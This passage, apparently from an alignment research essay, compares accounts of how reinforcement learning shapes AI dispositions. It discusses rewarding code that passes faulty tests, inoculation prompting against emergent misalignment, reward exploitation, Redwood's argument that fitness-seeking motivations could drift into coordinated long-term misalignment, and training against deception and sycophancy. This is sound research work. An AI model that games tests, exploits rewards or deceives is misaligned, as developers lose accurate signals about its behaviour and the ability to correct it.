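| Reward honest answers about one subject | Honesty on that subject grows, and spreads if a more general pattern also earns the reward | Other traits of honest characters grow too, on other subjects as well |
| Reward code that passes faulty tests | Motivations to score well gain on the motivation to do what the developer intended | The Assistant becomes more like a person who cheats |
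| Reward the same code, but ask for it in the prompt | Following instructions now earns the reward, so that motivation keeps its influence | The code no longer suggests a bad character, so less spreads |

The last row describes inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues report that training a model on insecure code no longer makes it broadly misaligned when the prompt explicitly asks for such code. They count this as evidence for their account, but the selection model also gives a reason to use the technique, so the result does little to distinguish between the two accounts.

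The positions are closer than they first appear. The selection model includes a prior, which is everything other than reward that makes some patterns more likely than others, including the characters learned in pretraining. In the small model above, honesty and the drive to pass training earned the same reward, so their starting ratio determined the outcome. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how completely characters explain an assistant's behaviour. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether training selects familiar characters with their usual traits, or selects motivations such as reward-seeking that may have no close human model.

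According to the selection model, imitation of the pretraining text should matter less as reinforcement learning optimises behaviour harder. If so, side effects would follow human associations between traits in lightly trained models, and would depend more on what the reward missed as training increased. The favourable results in *Teaching Claude Why* come mostly from mid-sized and small models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

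A model's dispositions may continue to change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motivations to do well only where others can check are unstable and could develop during use into more coordinated, long-term misalignment, for example through context that copies of a model share. If that happened, a measurement taken at the end of training would soon be out of date, even with the weights unchanged.

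One recent experiment comes close to strengthening dispositions one at a time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, with each agent working on a single failure. The best methods substantially reduced the targeted failure, kept most of the model's general capability and carried over to a held-out benchmark and longer audits. This shows that training can target a failure without badly damaging the model, but separability is a stronger claim. To test it, one could measure all ten failures after each of the ten training runs, producing a grid like the toy model's grid of responses. Repeating this with models pretrained from different random weights would then distinguish accidental side effects from those caused by shared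 meaning, as in the last section's retraining test.
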